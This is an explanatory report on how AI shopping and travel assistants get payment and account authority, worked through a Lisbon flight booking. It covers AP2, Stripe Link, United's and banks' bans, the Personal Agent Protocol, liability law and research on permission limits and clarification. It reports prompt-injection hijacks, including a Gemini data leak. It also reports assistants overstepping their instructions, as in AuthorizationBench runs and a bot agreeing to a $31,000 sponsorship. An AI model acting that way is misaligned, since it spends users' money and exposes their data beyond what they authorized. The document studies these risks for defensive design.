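| Refund terms, if the user cares about them | None |
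| Ana as the only invitee | None |

AP2 also has a condition on the execution date, but this is the date of the payment and not of the flight.

The list of acceptable items works well for shoes, because a user who would accept either a red or a blue pair can list both product codes and leave. Flight offers usually get their codes when someone searches, and the codes soon expire, so the user can't list next week's offers today. AP2's documentation mentions a similar request, for two concert tickets near the main stage at no more than $1,000. The standard conditions can enforce the $1,000 limit but have no field for how close the seats are to the stage.

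AP2 allows new conditions, so the airline industry could define one with fields for airports, dates, stops and the traveller's name. Whoever defines it must specify how to evaluate it, and each airline would then need to add those details to its checkout and run the check. AP2 would therefore need the same cooperation from airlines as PAuth does, but airlines might cooperate sooner because they could receive a signed promise to pay along with the conditions. AP2 also keeps the price condition in the payment mandate, so the airline needn't see how much the user is willing to spend, whereas PAuth reveals this to the airline. This would protect the user only if the airline couldn't read a payment mandate that passed through its systems inside the token.

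If a seller can't tell whether an order meets a condition, it can ask the user to approve the final purchase. That is safer than guessing, but a cheap fare may sell out while the user is asleep.

The conditions themselves may be wrong. The assistant drafts the mandates from its understanding of the request, and AP2 doesn't specify how. The user sees the conditions on the trusted screen but has to notice if the assistant has written $7,000 instead of $700. AP2 defines a price range in cents, but the short example beside the definition gives a maximum of 100.50, which looks like dollars. A wallet that read 70000 as dollars would set the limit at $70,000 instead of $700. The currencies also have to match, so a limit of $700 would reject a €620 ticket whatever the exchange rate.

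AP2's protection against buying twice depends partly on the assistant, which must not present another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one. A hijacked assistant might ignore this rule, and AP2 treats the assistant as a potential attacker. Under AP2, the company that checks budgets and repeated payments is supposed to track earlier payments. A wallet that did the same for the Lisbon mandate could refuse a second ticket without relying on the assistant.

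AP2 recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows, and its sample mandate lasts one hour. A user waiting for a fare to drop might need one that lasts for weeks, and a hijacked assistant could use it at any time before it expires.

Link requires the user to approve every spend request, so the assistant can't yet buy anything while the user is unavailable. Stripe plans to let people set spending limits and choose when an assistant can act without further approval, according to its *Giving agents the ability to pay*.

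### Holds, split charges and later fees

The amount an airline requests when the assistant books may differ from what the user finally pays. With Link, a hold goes on the user's card as soon as the user approves the request, before the assistant has bought anything. If the booking then fails, the user may see a pending charge of $640 but have no ticket. Link advises users to check with the seller before approving another request for the same purchase.

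After authorizing a payment, a seller has up to seven days to collect the money before the authorization expires. That should be enough for an airline that issues the ticket the same day, but a hotel that collects payment at the end of a stay in March couldn't use a card that the assistant obtained in December.

A single-use card allows only one payment, so it would also decline a bag fee that the airline charged separately, even if the total stayed under $700. AP2 has a related problem because its standard rule for items doesn't let one open mandate cover several checkouts. If the cheapest trip went out on one airline and back on another, the assistant would therefore need two mandates. AP2's designers say that a future version could allow split orders, but that it would have to prevent duplicate purchases.

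The price may also change between approval and payment. Some websites reveal taxes only after the buyer enters a card number. With Link, the assistant can ask to raise the amount on an unused card, and the user has to approve the new total. Stripe doesn't guarantee that this will work, and recommends cancelling the request and starting again if the increase fails.

Suppose the user changes the return flight in February and the airline charges a $150 fee. The single-use card from December no longer works, so the assistant has to ask for approval again. This is mostly an advantage, because the original approval can't be used to pay for changes the user never considered. If the airline instead cancels the flight and refunds the fare, the money may go back to the single-use card, and Link then has to pass it on to the user's own account. Link recommends keeping the airline's refund confirmation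 in case the money doesn't arrive.

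## The case for keeping outside assistants out or read-only

A single-use card limits what an assistant can pay, but an assistant with the user's airline password can also spend miles and change other bookings without charging the card. An airline or a bank can prevent this by blocking outside assistants or giving them read-only access. Several large American companies did one or the other in the autumn of 2026.

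Software that signs in with a customer's password looks like the customer, so the company can't tell which actions the customer approved. If an assistant moves $5,000 to the wrong person, the bank's records show the customer moving it. People who favor keeping outside assistants out or read-only conclude that a company in this position shouldn't let software act as the customer at all. They could also point out that assistants overreached in about a fifth of AuthorizationBench runs, although the tasks were designed to elicit overreach, and that people often approve overreach when asked.

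A bank can enforce read-only access without knowing anything about the task, which is a practical advantage over the finer limits in PAuth or AP2. A prompt injection can't move money through a read-only connection.

### United's ban

United Airlines announced on 11 November that it would stop unauthorized personal assistants from booking its flights. According to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*, United warned that customers who share a login with an assistant risk exposing private details, and that the assistant might then buy something by mistake, change the account or use the customer's miles. United also argued that an assistant could break federal rules at check-in, when passengers must confirm that their bags contain no banned substances such as explosives.

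The last reason is valid but limited. An assistant hasn't seen the suitcase, so its confirmation of the contents would be worthless. But the airline could put that one question to the passenger and let the assistant do the rest of check-in. Passengers also don't have to declare what's in their luggage when they buy a ticket, so the check-in rules are a poor reason to keep assistants out of booking.

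*United Airlines Moves To Ban Use Of AI Agents In Booking Flights* (Burg, 2026) quotes Shem Malmquist, an aviation safety expert and former pilot, who says that an assistant may make decisions or statements that the passenger "may later plausibly say they did not make or authorize". This argument applies to booking too. If a passenger disputed what they had agreed to, the airline's own records couldn't settle the matter.

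United's ban covers its website and app, as well as travel agencies and price-comparison sites. According to Colhoun in *United Airlines Blocks Unauthorized Third-Party AI Bookings*, agencies and comparison sites can't let a customer's assistant book United flights, and they need United's permission to book them with their own AI tools. Colhoun also relays a report that United has changed its Contract of Carriage, the terms that come with every ticket, to prohibit reservations managed by AI. United reserves the right to cancel such reservations without notice, though it will honour those made before 11 November.

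Travellers can still use AI to plan. Islands' *One Popular US Airline Just Banned Third-Party AI Agents From Booking* mentions Google's "Flight Deals" and Kayak's AI Mode as tools that United accepts for finding fares, provided a person makes the final booking. If the airline for the Lisbon trip had the same policy, the assistant could find the $640 flight, but the user would have to enter the passport name and pay, which is little work for one ticket. The ban also covers assistants that ask before buying. Muse requires the user's approval for every purchase, but a user who checked and approved the exact flight would still break United's rules.

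### Banks and Amazon

Amazon blocked Muse in September, two months before United acted. Amazon has also sent legal demands to Perplexity over the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser, according to The National Law Review.

| Firm | Announced or effective | What it does about outside assistants | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | 13 October | Blocks them from acting in customers' accounts | Reading data such as balances through open banking providers |
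| Charles Schwab | 16 October | Blocks unauthorized assistants that try to move clients' money | Plans connections that can read information but not move money |
| Citigroup | 16 October | Forbids them to log in to accounts or make transactions | Limited reading through certain open banking providers |
| Wells Fargo | Terms effective 24 November | Doesn't block them, but makes the customer responsible for what they do | Use at the customer's own risk |

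Open banking providers, such as Plaid, fetch account data for other programs with the customer's permission. JPMorgan, Citigroup and Schwab distinguish between reading data through a controlled connection and logging in as the customer. Wells Fargo gives the assistant access and changes who pays for its mistakes. JPMorgan is doing some of both, because Chase's new terms, effective 1 January 2027, also treat an assistant's instructions as the customer's own.

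Bank of America has taken the milder step of advising customers not to share their online banking passwords with AI tools, according to Jolyen's *United Airlines Blocks AI Agents From Booking Flights Over Security Risks*.

Companies have to recognize an assistant before they can block it. Schwab's chief executive said the firm stops unauthorized assistants 10 to 20 times a week, but that figure can't include any it failed to notice. PYMNTS found that only 23% of merchants could clearly identify traffic from AI. A block therefore works best against assistants that identify themselves or behave predictably, and less well against those that imitate a person. United's right to cancel bookings partly makes up for this, since the airline can act on an assistant it discovers months later. The Lisbon user could therefore lose the flight in February even if the assistant had bought the right ticket.

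### What else the companies are protecting

United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, gave another reason the day before the announcement. "To be honest, I don't want to create another middleman," he said, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Engadget's *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights*. Airlines already compete for customers through search engines, comparison sites and travel agencies, some of which charge for the sale. Marty St. George, JetBlue's president, said airlines worry that AI intermediaries might eventually charge them too. Henry Harteveldt, an aviation analyst, told CBS News that searches cost airlines money and that United wants to avoid paying for a surge of bot searches.

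Banks have a financial interest in preventing assistants from moving deposits. The National Law Review cites a warning from Torsten Slok, chief economist at Apollo Global Management, that assistants could automatically move money from checking accounts that pay about 0.1% into alternatives that pay between 3.3% and 5%. On a balance of $10,000, the customer would earn $330 to $500 a year instead of $10. By one estimate, this would cost banks $47 billion a year. A read-only connection prevents theft, but it would also block useful transfers that the customer requested.

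Some companies also want customers to use the company's assistant rather than an outside one. Schwab has launched one called Charley, and Airbnb will begin introducing a travel assistant in the first half of 2027, according to PYMNTS. A company's own assistant can be easier to secure because the company knows which model the assistant uses and what it can do. The assistant is also unlikely to recommend a competitor.

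The attacks on Gemini and the errors by Instinct would be reasons for caution even if United had no direct sales to defend. In O'Connell's *United is the first airline to ban bookings from Meta's AI agent*, Boris Kreiman, who runs a company that builds AI agents, accepts that an assistant could drain a customer's miles but says that the ban "conveniently protects United's direct-booking economics". He suggests judging companies by whether they build a secure, official way for assistants to reach their fares. United says it could authorize assistants, but Colhoun reports that no agreements are in place, so a ban on unauthorized assistants currently excludes all of them.

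Other companies have made different choices. Southwest lets ChatGPT users see its flights and then continue to its website. The Indian Express' *United Airlines moves to block AI agents from its platform* notes that Walmart has partnered with Muse, and Expedia and Booking are working with OpenAI. On 12 November, the day after United's announcement, PhocusWire's *United Airlines News* listed the Travelport booking under a headline about "pitching airline control". That booking used a shared ticketing system, and the customer approved the flight, so an airline could accept similar bookings without giving anyone a customer's password.

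Companies that ban outside assistants currently lose little business. Uber handled 320 million trips and deliveries in the week of Halloween, of which AI agents accounted for 500 food orders and four rides. At Booking Holdings, traffic from language models accounts for less than 1% of room nights. These low numbers also mean the bans have so far prevented few bad bookings.

#### What read-only access leaves exposed

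An assistant with read-only access to a bank account can't empty it, but the transactions may show that the user sees a psychiatrist or has fallen behind on the rent. Blocking payments at the bank doesn't control what the assistant does with that information elsewhere. If the assistant can also send email or create calendar events, a prompt injection could make it pass the transactions on, as Gemini did with information about private meetings in the attack that Miggo disclosed. The assistant may also keep the information after the user disconnects the account. One Instinct user received a summary of his emails hours after disconnecting his.

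Read-only access to an airline account would similarly expose past and future trips and perhaps a passport number. The Lisbon request needs none of these. A search that doesn't require an account would be enough to find the flight and would expose less than the read-only access that banks offer as the safe option.

Kreiman warns that the bans could also lead customers who can't use an official route to paste their passwords into an untrustworthy service. And losing an assistant may be more than a minor inconvenience for travellers who chose one because they find airline websites hard to read or can't use a mouse.

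### A middle course: the Personal Agent Protocol

Meta and Sierra, a customer service AI company, are leading work on the Personal Agent Protocol (Poppy), a standard that would give companies more choices than blocking an assistant or giving it a full login. They announced it on 6 October with partners including Instinct, Shopify, Stripe and Walmart. Three days later they published a draft, and 35 more organizations joined as design partners, including OpenAI and Visa. (Sierra's co-founder, Bret Taylor, sits on OpenAI's board, according to Sierra's *Bret Taylor*.) Version 1.0 followed on 13 November, and PyTorchKR's *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026) reports more than 100 partners.

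If an airline adopted the protocol, the Lisbon booking might start like this.

1. The airline publishes a file at a standard address on its website. The file lists the permissions it offers and the ways an assistant can connect.
2. The assistant reads the file and starts a session as a guest, which may be enough to search for fares.
3. If the assistant needs the user's account, the user signs in on the airline's own page and decides whether the assistant can view the account, make changes, or both.
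4. The assistant can then use the airline's API, talk to its customer service agent or browse its website, all in the same session. The assistant's browser proves which session it belongs to, and the airline applies the user's choices on every page.

The fourth step lets the airline tell the assistant's browser from the user's and restrict it, which addresses a problem that PAuth leaves open. This works only for assistants that use the protocol. Muse now looks for the file at every site it visits, but another assistant could ignore the file and log in with a password. The protocol also lets a company accept the user's email and password from the assistant, though the company can still limit what that session may do.

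#### Why "write" is too broad for Lisbon

The example for version 0.1 on the Personal Agent Protocol website had two scopes, `poppy:read` and `poppy:write`. Buying a ticket changes something in the airline's system, so the Lisbon assistant would need permission to write. The same permission could let it buy a ticket to Lima, cancel the April trip or spend the miles. Neither scope has a field for a destination, a price or a number of tickets. Access also lasts until the user or the company revokes it, so the assistant would still have it after 16 March.

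Version 1.0 lets each company define its own scopes, which helps somewhat. In the sample that PyTorchKR reproduces, `orders:read` shows a customer's orders and bookings, while `orders:write` allows exchanges, returns and changes to bookings. The file can also include a warning that a scope permits irreversible changes. An airline could separate buying tickets from changing them, which would protect the April trip. But the assistant could still pay $2,000 for a business-class seat, so these scopes have the same limits as Google's calendar scopes, even though this system was designed for assistants.

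The airline could require the user's approval for each purchase, as the protocol's website suggests for hotel rooms. But signed approvals and payments tied to an approval are still on the roadmap. Until then, an airline that relies on the assistant to ask the user has to trust its report that the user said yes. The Paypers' report on the original announcement also listed more detailed permissions, with limits on specific actions, as a possible later addition.

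Some firms are trying to fill the gap sooner. Help Net Security's *Descope Envoy brings AI agent authentication to consumer apps* (2026) describes a product that supports the protocol and adds Rich Authorization Requests, the OAuth extension that can carry an amount or a guest list. Descope's own example is broader, letting an assistant place orders but keeping it out of account settings and payment methods. In another example, closer to the Lisbon request, the assistant finds a flight overnight, holds the fare, and sends the user an approval request with the airline, times and total to answer in the morning. The product was new in November and these are the vendor's descriptions, so they don't show how well it works.

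Adoption is also less advanced than the list of partners suggests. Turkish Airlines lets assistants look up fares, flight status and existing bookings, and asks the user to approve an upgrade before payment. It is still working on purchases within the conversation. Sierra listed Synchrony, a financial company, among the firms already applying the protocol, but Synchrony appears to be exploring it. Shopify publishes the file automatically for all its shops, but when PyTorchKR checked three on 17 November, their files used version 0.4, which isn't compatible with 1.0.

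### Who pays for a wrong ticket

Suppose a user asks for a flight on 12 March, but the assistant buys a $640 nonrefundable ticket for 13 March. The airline did what the assistant asked. American law has long covered this problem when the assistant is a person.

An agent has actual authority to do what it reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has told it. The Lisbon user asked for 12 March, so a human travel agent would have had no actual authority to book the 13th. The user might still have to pay because of apparent authority, which exists when something the principal said or did leads the other party to reasonably believe that the agent may act. A user who gives an assistant the password to an account with a saved card has given the airline good reason to think the purchase is genuine.

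Burg reports that Sebastian Heyneman, a technology start-up founder, asked an AI bot to help him get a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Against his instructions, the bot agreed to pay about $31,000 for a corporate sponsorship, which he said he couldn't afford. Under the rule on apparent authority, whether Heyneman was bound by the deal would depend largely on what he had done to make the bot look entitled to agree. An email from his own account would count against him more than one from an address that identified the sender as a bot.

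An AI assistant may not be an agent in the legal sense. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of the law that American courts often consult, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, even when the program malfunctions unexpectedly. The user would then be in the same position as someone who clicked on the wrong date. Most states have also adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can form a contract even if no person reviewed what it did. These rules make it likely that the user owes the airline $640.

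#### Whether the bank has to refund it

Federal rules protect customers from unauthorized payments, but a payment can exceed the user's instructions and still count as authorized. For debit cards and bank transfers, Regulation E doesn't treat a payment as unauthorized if the customer gave the card or password to the person who made it, unless the customer has told the bank that this person may no longer use it. The official commentary applies this rule even when the person goes beyond what the customer allowed. If a parent lends someone a debit card for groceries and that person buys a television, the parent can't recover the money from the bank. A user who gives an assistant a bank login would probably be treated the same way.

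Federal law limits a credit cardholder's loss from unauthorized use to $50, but the limit doesn't apply if the person using the card had apparent authority. In *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991), a company had let its chief pilot buy fuel with its card for certain flights. He also used it for other flights, and spent about $89,000. A federal appeals court held the company responsible because a fuel seller could reasonably take his possession of the card as permission to use it. An airline that receives the right card number from a signed-in account could make much the same argument.

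The new bank terms go further in the bank's favour. Wells Fargo treats every transaction that an assistant starts as authorized by the customer, and says it has no duty to monitor the assistant. Under Chase's terms, a customer who gives an assistant access authorizes everything it does. If an assistant with a Chase login sent $1,280 for two Lisbon tickets instead of $640 for one, Chase could treat the full $1,280 as authorized. However, federal law doesn't let a bank use a contract to take away Regulation E's protections, so these terms can't settle a case where the payment is unauthorized under that law.

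| What goes wrong with the Lisbon booking | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|
| The assistant buys a ticket for 13 March | The user, unless the airline lets them cancel |
| The assistant buys a second ticket | The user, on the same condition |
| A thief steals a credit card number from the assistant's maker and buys a ticket | The card company or the seller, apart from $50 at most |
| An injection makes the assistant buy a ticket in an attacker's name | Unclear |
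| The assistant buys the right ticket, and the airline cancels it under a ban | The user loses the trip, and any refund depends on the airline's terms and the law |

In the fourth row, the user could argue that the attacker made the purchase and never had permission. The bank could reply that the user gave the login to the assistant, and the assistant used it. Regulation E's commentary protects customers when a thief gets a card or password by fraud, but in an injection the attacker may never get either. Courts have yet to settle how these rules apply to an AI assistant under an attacker's influence, how far the new bank terms will hold, or whether an airline that bans assistants can still claim that it reasonably trusted one. The National Law Review reports that regulators have indicated that the law on authorization and liability may need clarifying.

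The user could instead seek the money from the assistant's maker, but its terms of service may well limit such claims.

#### The 24 hours after booking

A Department of Transportation rule is often the most useful protection for a plane ticket. If a passenger books directly with an airline at least seven days before departure, the airline must either hold the reservation at the quoted fare for 24 hours without payment or let the passenger cancel within 24 hours without a penalty. The rule covers American airlines and foreign airlines' flights from the United States. It applies to nonrefundable tickets, so a user who noticed the wrong date that evening could normally get the $640 back without proving whose mistake it was.

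The rule doesn't require online travel agencies to offer the same terms, though many do. An airline that offers a free hold doesn't also have to offer free cancellation. The 24 hours start at the booking, even if the assistant made it while the user was asleep or travelling. Even if the user gets a refund, the correct flight may cost $900 by then. An assistant should therefore send the user the ticket details immediately. If the airline offers holds, the assistant could reserve the flight overnight and delay payment until the user has checked it.

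#### How liability affects the design of access

Terms like Chase's and Wells Fargo's give a bank less reason to build a $700 limit, because the customer pays when an assistant spends more. The customer has a strong reason to want the limit but can't add it to the bank's systems.

An airline may have a reason not to learn what the user asked for. If it receives only an ordinary login and a card number, it can defend a wrong booking by saying that the purchase looked genuine. Learning the user's request through PAuth or a signed mandate would give the airline better evidence when the assistant booked correctly, but it would remove the airline's best defence when the assistant made a mistake. An airline that knew the user wanted to leave on 12 March could hardly claim it reasonably believed that the 13th was acceptable.

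Descope argues that companies that let assistants log in as customers will probably have to cover the cost of disputed orders, returns and customer service calls, regardless of their contracts. Scripps News' *United Airlines blocks AI assistants from booking flights* reports that United has promised guidance on where customers can get help if an assistant does something unintended. A limit that prevented a wrong purchase would save companies the work of dealing with it afterward.

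Banks may also benefit from offering an official route. According to the National Law Review, this would strengthen the argument that a customer who shared a password outside that route acted unreasonably. A federal rule on open banking could make the route profitable if it lets banks charge for access. A court has blocked enforcement of the 2024 version, which prohibited fees, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sent a proposed revision for White House review in August 2026.

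Lawmakers could instead make a company bear the loss when it could have checked a user's limit and didn't. That would give an airline a reason to compare the date on the ticket with the date in the request, but also another reason to ban assistants, since a ban would leave it with no limits to check.

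## Whether a request can be turned into exact limits before the work begins

A service can check a limit only if someone has stated it before the assistant acts. The Lisbon user stated several, including a nonstop flight and a $700 maximum price. Suppose the last nonstop seat sells out while the assistant is searching, and the best flight left has one stop and costs $560. That flight violates the nonstop limit, but the user might still want it.

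Sharma and colleagues, who designed PAuth, treat unclear requests and overly broad access as separate problems. OAuth grants too much access even for a request as clear as "transfer exactly $100 to Bob", so clearer wording wouldn't narrow the grant. For vague requests, they suggest that the assistant restate what it understood and the user confirm it, much as a travel agent reads back an itinerary before booking.

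This is a good argument for giving clear requests narrower access, but it doesn't show how many requests are clear. People often find out what they want by looking at what is available. The Lisbon user may have written "nonstop" assuming a nonstop flight was available, and might accept a connection for a lower fare or a better arrival time. A limit written before the search would then rule out flights the user would prefer.

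Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* that nobody may know at the start which data an assistant will need, because it decides what to do as it goes, partly from what its tools return. Their argument concerns the assistant's needs rather than the user's tastes, but uncertainty about either can prevent an exact limit from being set in advance.

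An assistant may need access to a user's messages even to clarify a request. In one task that Sharma and colleagues adapted, the assistant must invite a new colleague to Slack and add her to the "necessary channels", and the details are in a message from Bob. Their clarified version gives her name, her email address and two channels. Somebody had to read Bob's message to write that version, so an assistant clarifying the request itself would need to read messages before any exact limit existed.

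### When the nonstop sells out

Two users could send the Lisbon request in identical words and want different things. One would accept a $560 flight with a stop, while the other is travelling with a toddler and would rather stay home than change planes.

| Arrangement | User who would accept a stop | User who wouldn't |
|---|---|---|
| Strict limit: nonstop flights only | No ticket, and the $560 fare may disappear | No ticket, which is what the user wants |
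| Loose limit: any flight up to $700 | A $560 ticket the user is happy with | A $560 ticket the user can't use |
| Question to the user | The $560 ticket, if the user replies in time | No ticket, if the user reads the question properly |

The loose limit can also go wrong when the nonstop is still available. If the nonstop costs $640, the assistant could still buy the $560 flight with a stop, and even the first user might have paid $80 more to avoid the stop.

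A conditional limit would work better, such as "nonstop up to $700, or one stop up to $600 if no nonstop is left". But someone has to anticipate that the nonstop flights could sell out, and the limit may still not cover other unexpected options, such as a nonstop flight on the 11th.

The strict limit's mistake delays the first user, who may also have to pay a higher fare later, while the second user loses $560 under the loose limit unless they notice in time to cancel. If the limit allows the assistant to place a free hold on the $560 seat, it can ask the user first with much less risk that the fare will rise while it waits for an answer.

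PAuth sets a strict limit, but a service asks the user about any call that doesn't fit the request. So both sides accept that the user will sometimes be asked. They disagree about how often that would happen, and about whether a program can set the right limits the rest of the time.

### Matching a request to the tools it needs

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) argues against relying on the wording of a request alone, because users give poor instructions and attackers inject their own. It proposes translating instructions into structured permissions that people can review. In *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching* (2025), El Helou, Troiani and colleagues tested the first step of such a translation, which is to work out which tools a task needs.

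In one design, a trusted program sends the user's request to the authorization server, so the assistant can't rewrite it. When the assistant asks for a tool, a language model on the server compares the request with the tool's name and description and decides whether the task needs that tool. If so, the server issues a token that lets the assistant use it.

The ASTRA dataset draws on 352 tools from 12 public servers. GPT-4o wrote three tasks for each set of one, two or three tools, each worded to require the tools without asking for them directly. The researchers then added requests for wrong tools, 80% of them from the same server as the right tool and 20% from a different one. They repeated the test on tasks from Toucan, a public collection. GPT-4o also did the matching.

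The table separates errors that block a task from errors that grant too much access. The rates for unneeded tools can be calculated from the precision, recall and accuracy that El Helou and colleagues report.

| Tools the task needs | ASTRA: needed tools refused | ASTRA: unneeded tools approved | Toucan: needed tools refused | Toucan: unneeded tools approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1% | 7% | 0% | 19% |
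| Two | 18% | 10% | 12% | 23% |
| Three | 43% | 13% | 14% | 22% |

On ASTRA, blocking errors grow much faster than excessive grants as tasks get longer. Each additional tool a task needs also adds a chance of failure, because refusing one needed tool can stop the whole task. If the model judged three tools independently and accepted each with a probability of 0.57, it would accept all three only 19% of the time. El Helou and colleagues report a false negative rate of 0.78 for three-tool tasks, probably the share of tasks in which the model refused at least one needed tool.

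The Lisbon request needs at least three tools, to search, buy and create an event. It mentions booking and the calendar plainly, which makes it more like a Toucan task. El Helou and colleagues think the model refused fewer needed tools on Toucan because those tasks often read like a list of actions. The same calculation with Toucan's figures gives a 64% chance of getting all three tools. However, the model also approved more unneeded tools on Toucan, so plain wording didn't keep it from approving too many.

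They also tried a stricter method on single-tool tasks. A model described the ideal tool for the task, and the server approved a request only if the requested tool was the closest match to that description and similar enough. It approved about 1% of unneeded tools in ASTRA but refused 45% of needed ones.

GPT-4o is an old model, and a newer one would probably make fewer mistakes. El Helou and colleagues' test was also harder because tools were judged separately, and a preliminary lookup can seem pointless by itself. In PAuth's tests, models wrote out the whole task as a program and made no mistakes on 100 clarified requests. But El Helou and colleagues tested only whether a model can identify the tools a task needs. Even a model that did this perfectly would let the Lisbon assistant create events without limiting whom it could invite.

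#### Changing a limit during the task

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) surveys several ways to select scopes for a task and concludes that delegation also needs rules for maintaining the scope as the work changes. *AC4A* (2026) describes a prototype that does some of this. A user can write "grant access to calendar for July to see my schedule", and a language model turns it into a formal permission. If the system later refuses a request, it shows the user what access is missing. When the flight is sold out, the Lisbon user could add permission for flights with one stop.

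Taking access away can be harder. If a user has granted access to the calendar for all of 2026 and also for October, deleting the October permission changes nothing, because the 2026 permission still covers that month. Michael and Roesner found that most commercial assistants let users edit or revoke permissions. Few research systems do, and this is a serious gap for anyone whose plans change.

*From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) trains a model to set narrower limits when it delegates parts of a task. In one example, the model had to decide whether satellite images, survey data and legal documents justified a boundary change. It gave each of three specialist assistants only the tools and files for its share of the work. The task still succeeded, but one example can't show how often such limits would block a task.

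### Predicting what a user would allow

When a request doesn't specify a limit, a program could guess it from the user's earlier decisions. Wu and colleagues asked 205 people to train an imaginary assistant by deciding what data it could share with tools for travel, banking and other purposes. For each item, they could answer "always", "yes, but ask me next time", "no, but ask me next time" or "never". A quarter of the permission questions included data the task didn't need.

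Almost all participants (97%) shared unnecessary data at least once, and 91.1% withheld necessary data at least once. They were more careful with sensitive items, withholding passport information 54% of the time even though some bookings require it. When they thought an unneeded item was necessary, they shared it 78% of the time.

The researchers then used a language model to predict each person's decisions from their background, their earlier answers and the choices of similar people. The model was right 85.1% of the time, and both kinds of error fell as it received more of that person's history.

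| Earlier tasks in the person's history | Data the person would share, but the model withheld | Data the person would withhold, but the model shared |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 30.6% |
| 1 to 4 | 20.9% | 25.4% |
| 4 to 16 | 14.8% | 15.2% |

Accuracy rose to 94.4% when the model decided only the cases it was most confident about, but these were 25.9% of the total, so the user would have to decide the rest.

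These figures probably make travel look easier than it is. Wu and colleagues tested the model only on "always" and "never" answers, which left out the decisions people wanted to make case by case. For the travel-booking tool, 55% of answers were one of the two "ask me next time" options. Participants were also less consistent about travel than about entertainment or smart homes. The model is meant to match what people would choose, so even a perfect prediction would allow too much sharing if the person would.

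Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem with phone apps in *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*. They collected 14,682 permission decisions and 307 short statements of people's privacy preferences. Language models' decisions matched the majority's choice in up to 86% of cases, but matched some individuals' choices in as few as 27%. Giving a model a person's statement improved agreement overall, but following the statement strictly could make the results less safe because people tended to grant too much access.

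The researchers also showed people some decisions where the model's choice had differed from theirs, along with the model's explanation. People then preferred the model's choice 49% of the time. This somewhat supports the view that a person's first instruction may not be what they want after more thought, although allowing an app to use a camera is a much simpler choice than picking a flight.

### Whether assistants ask about what is missing

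An assistant could avoid much of this guessing by asking the user. In AuthorizationBench, Zhang and colleagues found less overreach in runs where the assistant asked the user before finishing. The best recent evidence on incomplete requests comes from *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026). It has 48 computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions or transcribing audio, and six incomplete versions of each, in which the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. Five models ran every version in four harnesses, including OpenClaw, for a total of 20,160 runs.

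Nobody answered the assistants' questions. To estimate what answers would have achieved, the researchers replaced the result of each run in which an assistant asked a question with the same assistant's average result on the complete task. The table shows the task versions with information missing.

| What was missing | Completed the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both | Did both, if users had answered (estimate) |
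|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| The context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| The constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

The assistant usually failed to finish when it wasn't given a goal, and a user would notice that. It finished as often without the constraints as with them, but almost always broke them when it hadn't seen them. It also seldom asked whether there were any, so answers would have helped little.

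If the Lisbon user forgot to write "nonstop", the assistant could buy the $560 ticket. A program that derived its limits from the same request wouldn't block the purchase, because it would have no rule about stops. Huang and colleagues advise users to state their constraints first.

On average, three of the four harnesses asked questions in only 8.5% to 10.7% of incomplete runs, while the fourth, NullClaw, asked them in 26.6%. The choice of harness affected this rate more than the choice of model, so developers may be able to get more questions from the models they already use by changing the harness.

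An assistant can also ask for missing details too late. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three older models 100 incomplete office tasks each. GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In the sessions where they asked, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through its actions and Claude Sonnet 4.5's came 50% of the way through, by which point a travel assistant might already have paid for a booking.

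*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) reports that telling a model to ask more questions doesn't work well. The models tested either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to get the missing information. Li and colleagues instead train a model with two rewards. The first is larger when the user's reply makes the correct answer more probable, which teaches the model to ask useful questions. The second depends on whether the request was ambiguous, which teaches it when to ask.

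*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes an assistant that asks a question after a tool call fails for lack of information, and only if the answer should help it understand the user's goal. This would work for the sold-out flight, because the failed search gives the assistant a clear reason to ask. It would help less with refund terms, because booking a nonrefundable ticket doesn't cause an error.

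### Letting the user's choice set the limit

If the user picks the flight, no program has to work out what they would have accepted. Roesner and colleagues proposed this approach, called user-driven access control, in 2012. Sharma and colleagues describe it as a trusted part of the screen that treats something the user does anyway as permission for that one action. For example, when a user drags a file onto an upload box, the system permits only the upload of that file.

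Here is how it might work for Lisbon.

1. The assistant searches for flights and sends a shortlist to a trusted screen that it can't control.
2. The screen gets the price, times and stops from the airline and shows them to the user.
3. The user taps the $560 flight. That gives the assistant permission to buy one ticket for that flight, at that price and in the user's name.
4. The user picks Ana from a list of contacts on a similar screen, and the assistant may add that one address to one event.

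A sold-out nonstop causes little trouble when the user chooses from a list of the remaining flights. A user traveling with a toddler can see that a flight has a stop and close the screen without booking. Choosing from a list may also hold people's attention better than another yes-or-no prompt, but a list with only one flight is effectively a yes-or-no prompt too.

The assistant still decides what goes on the shortlist. A prompt injection could make it leave out a $450 flight, and the user would pick the best of what remained. The screen could prevent this by running its own search, but someone would have to build and pay for that. The screen must also ignore clicks from the assistant, which is difficult if the assistant controls the whole browser.

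| Step of the trip | Can the user's choice set the limit? |
|---|---|
| Searching for fares | No, because the search comes before the choice |
| Buying the ticket | Yes |
| Adding a seat or a bag | Yes, if the screen offers them |
| Inviting Ana | Yes |
| Entering the flight times in the calendar | Yes, if the calendar can copy them from the chosen flight |
| Finding an hour when Ana is free | No, because the assistant has to read her availability first |
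| Buying overnight when the fare drops | No, because the user is asleep |
| Accepting a new flight after a cancellation | Yes, but only once the user is available |

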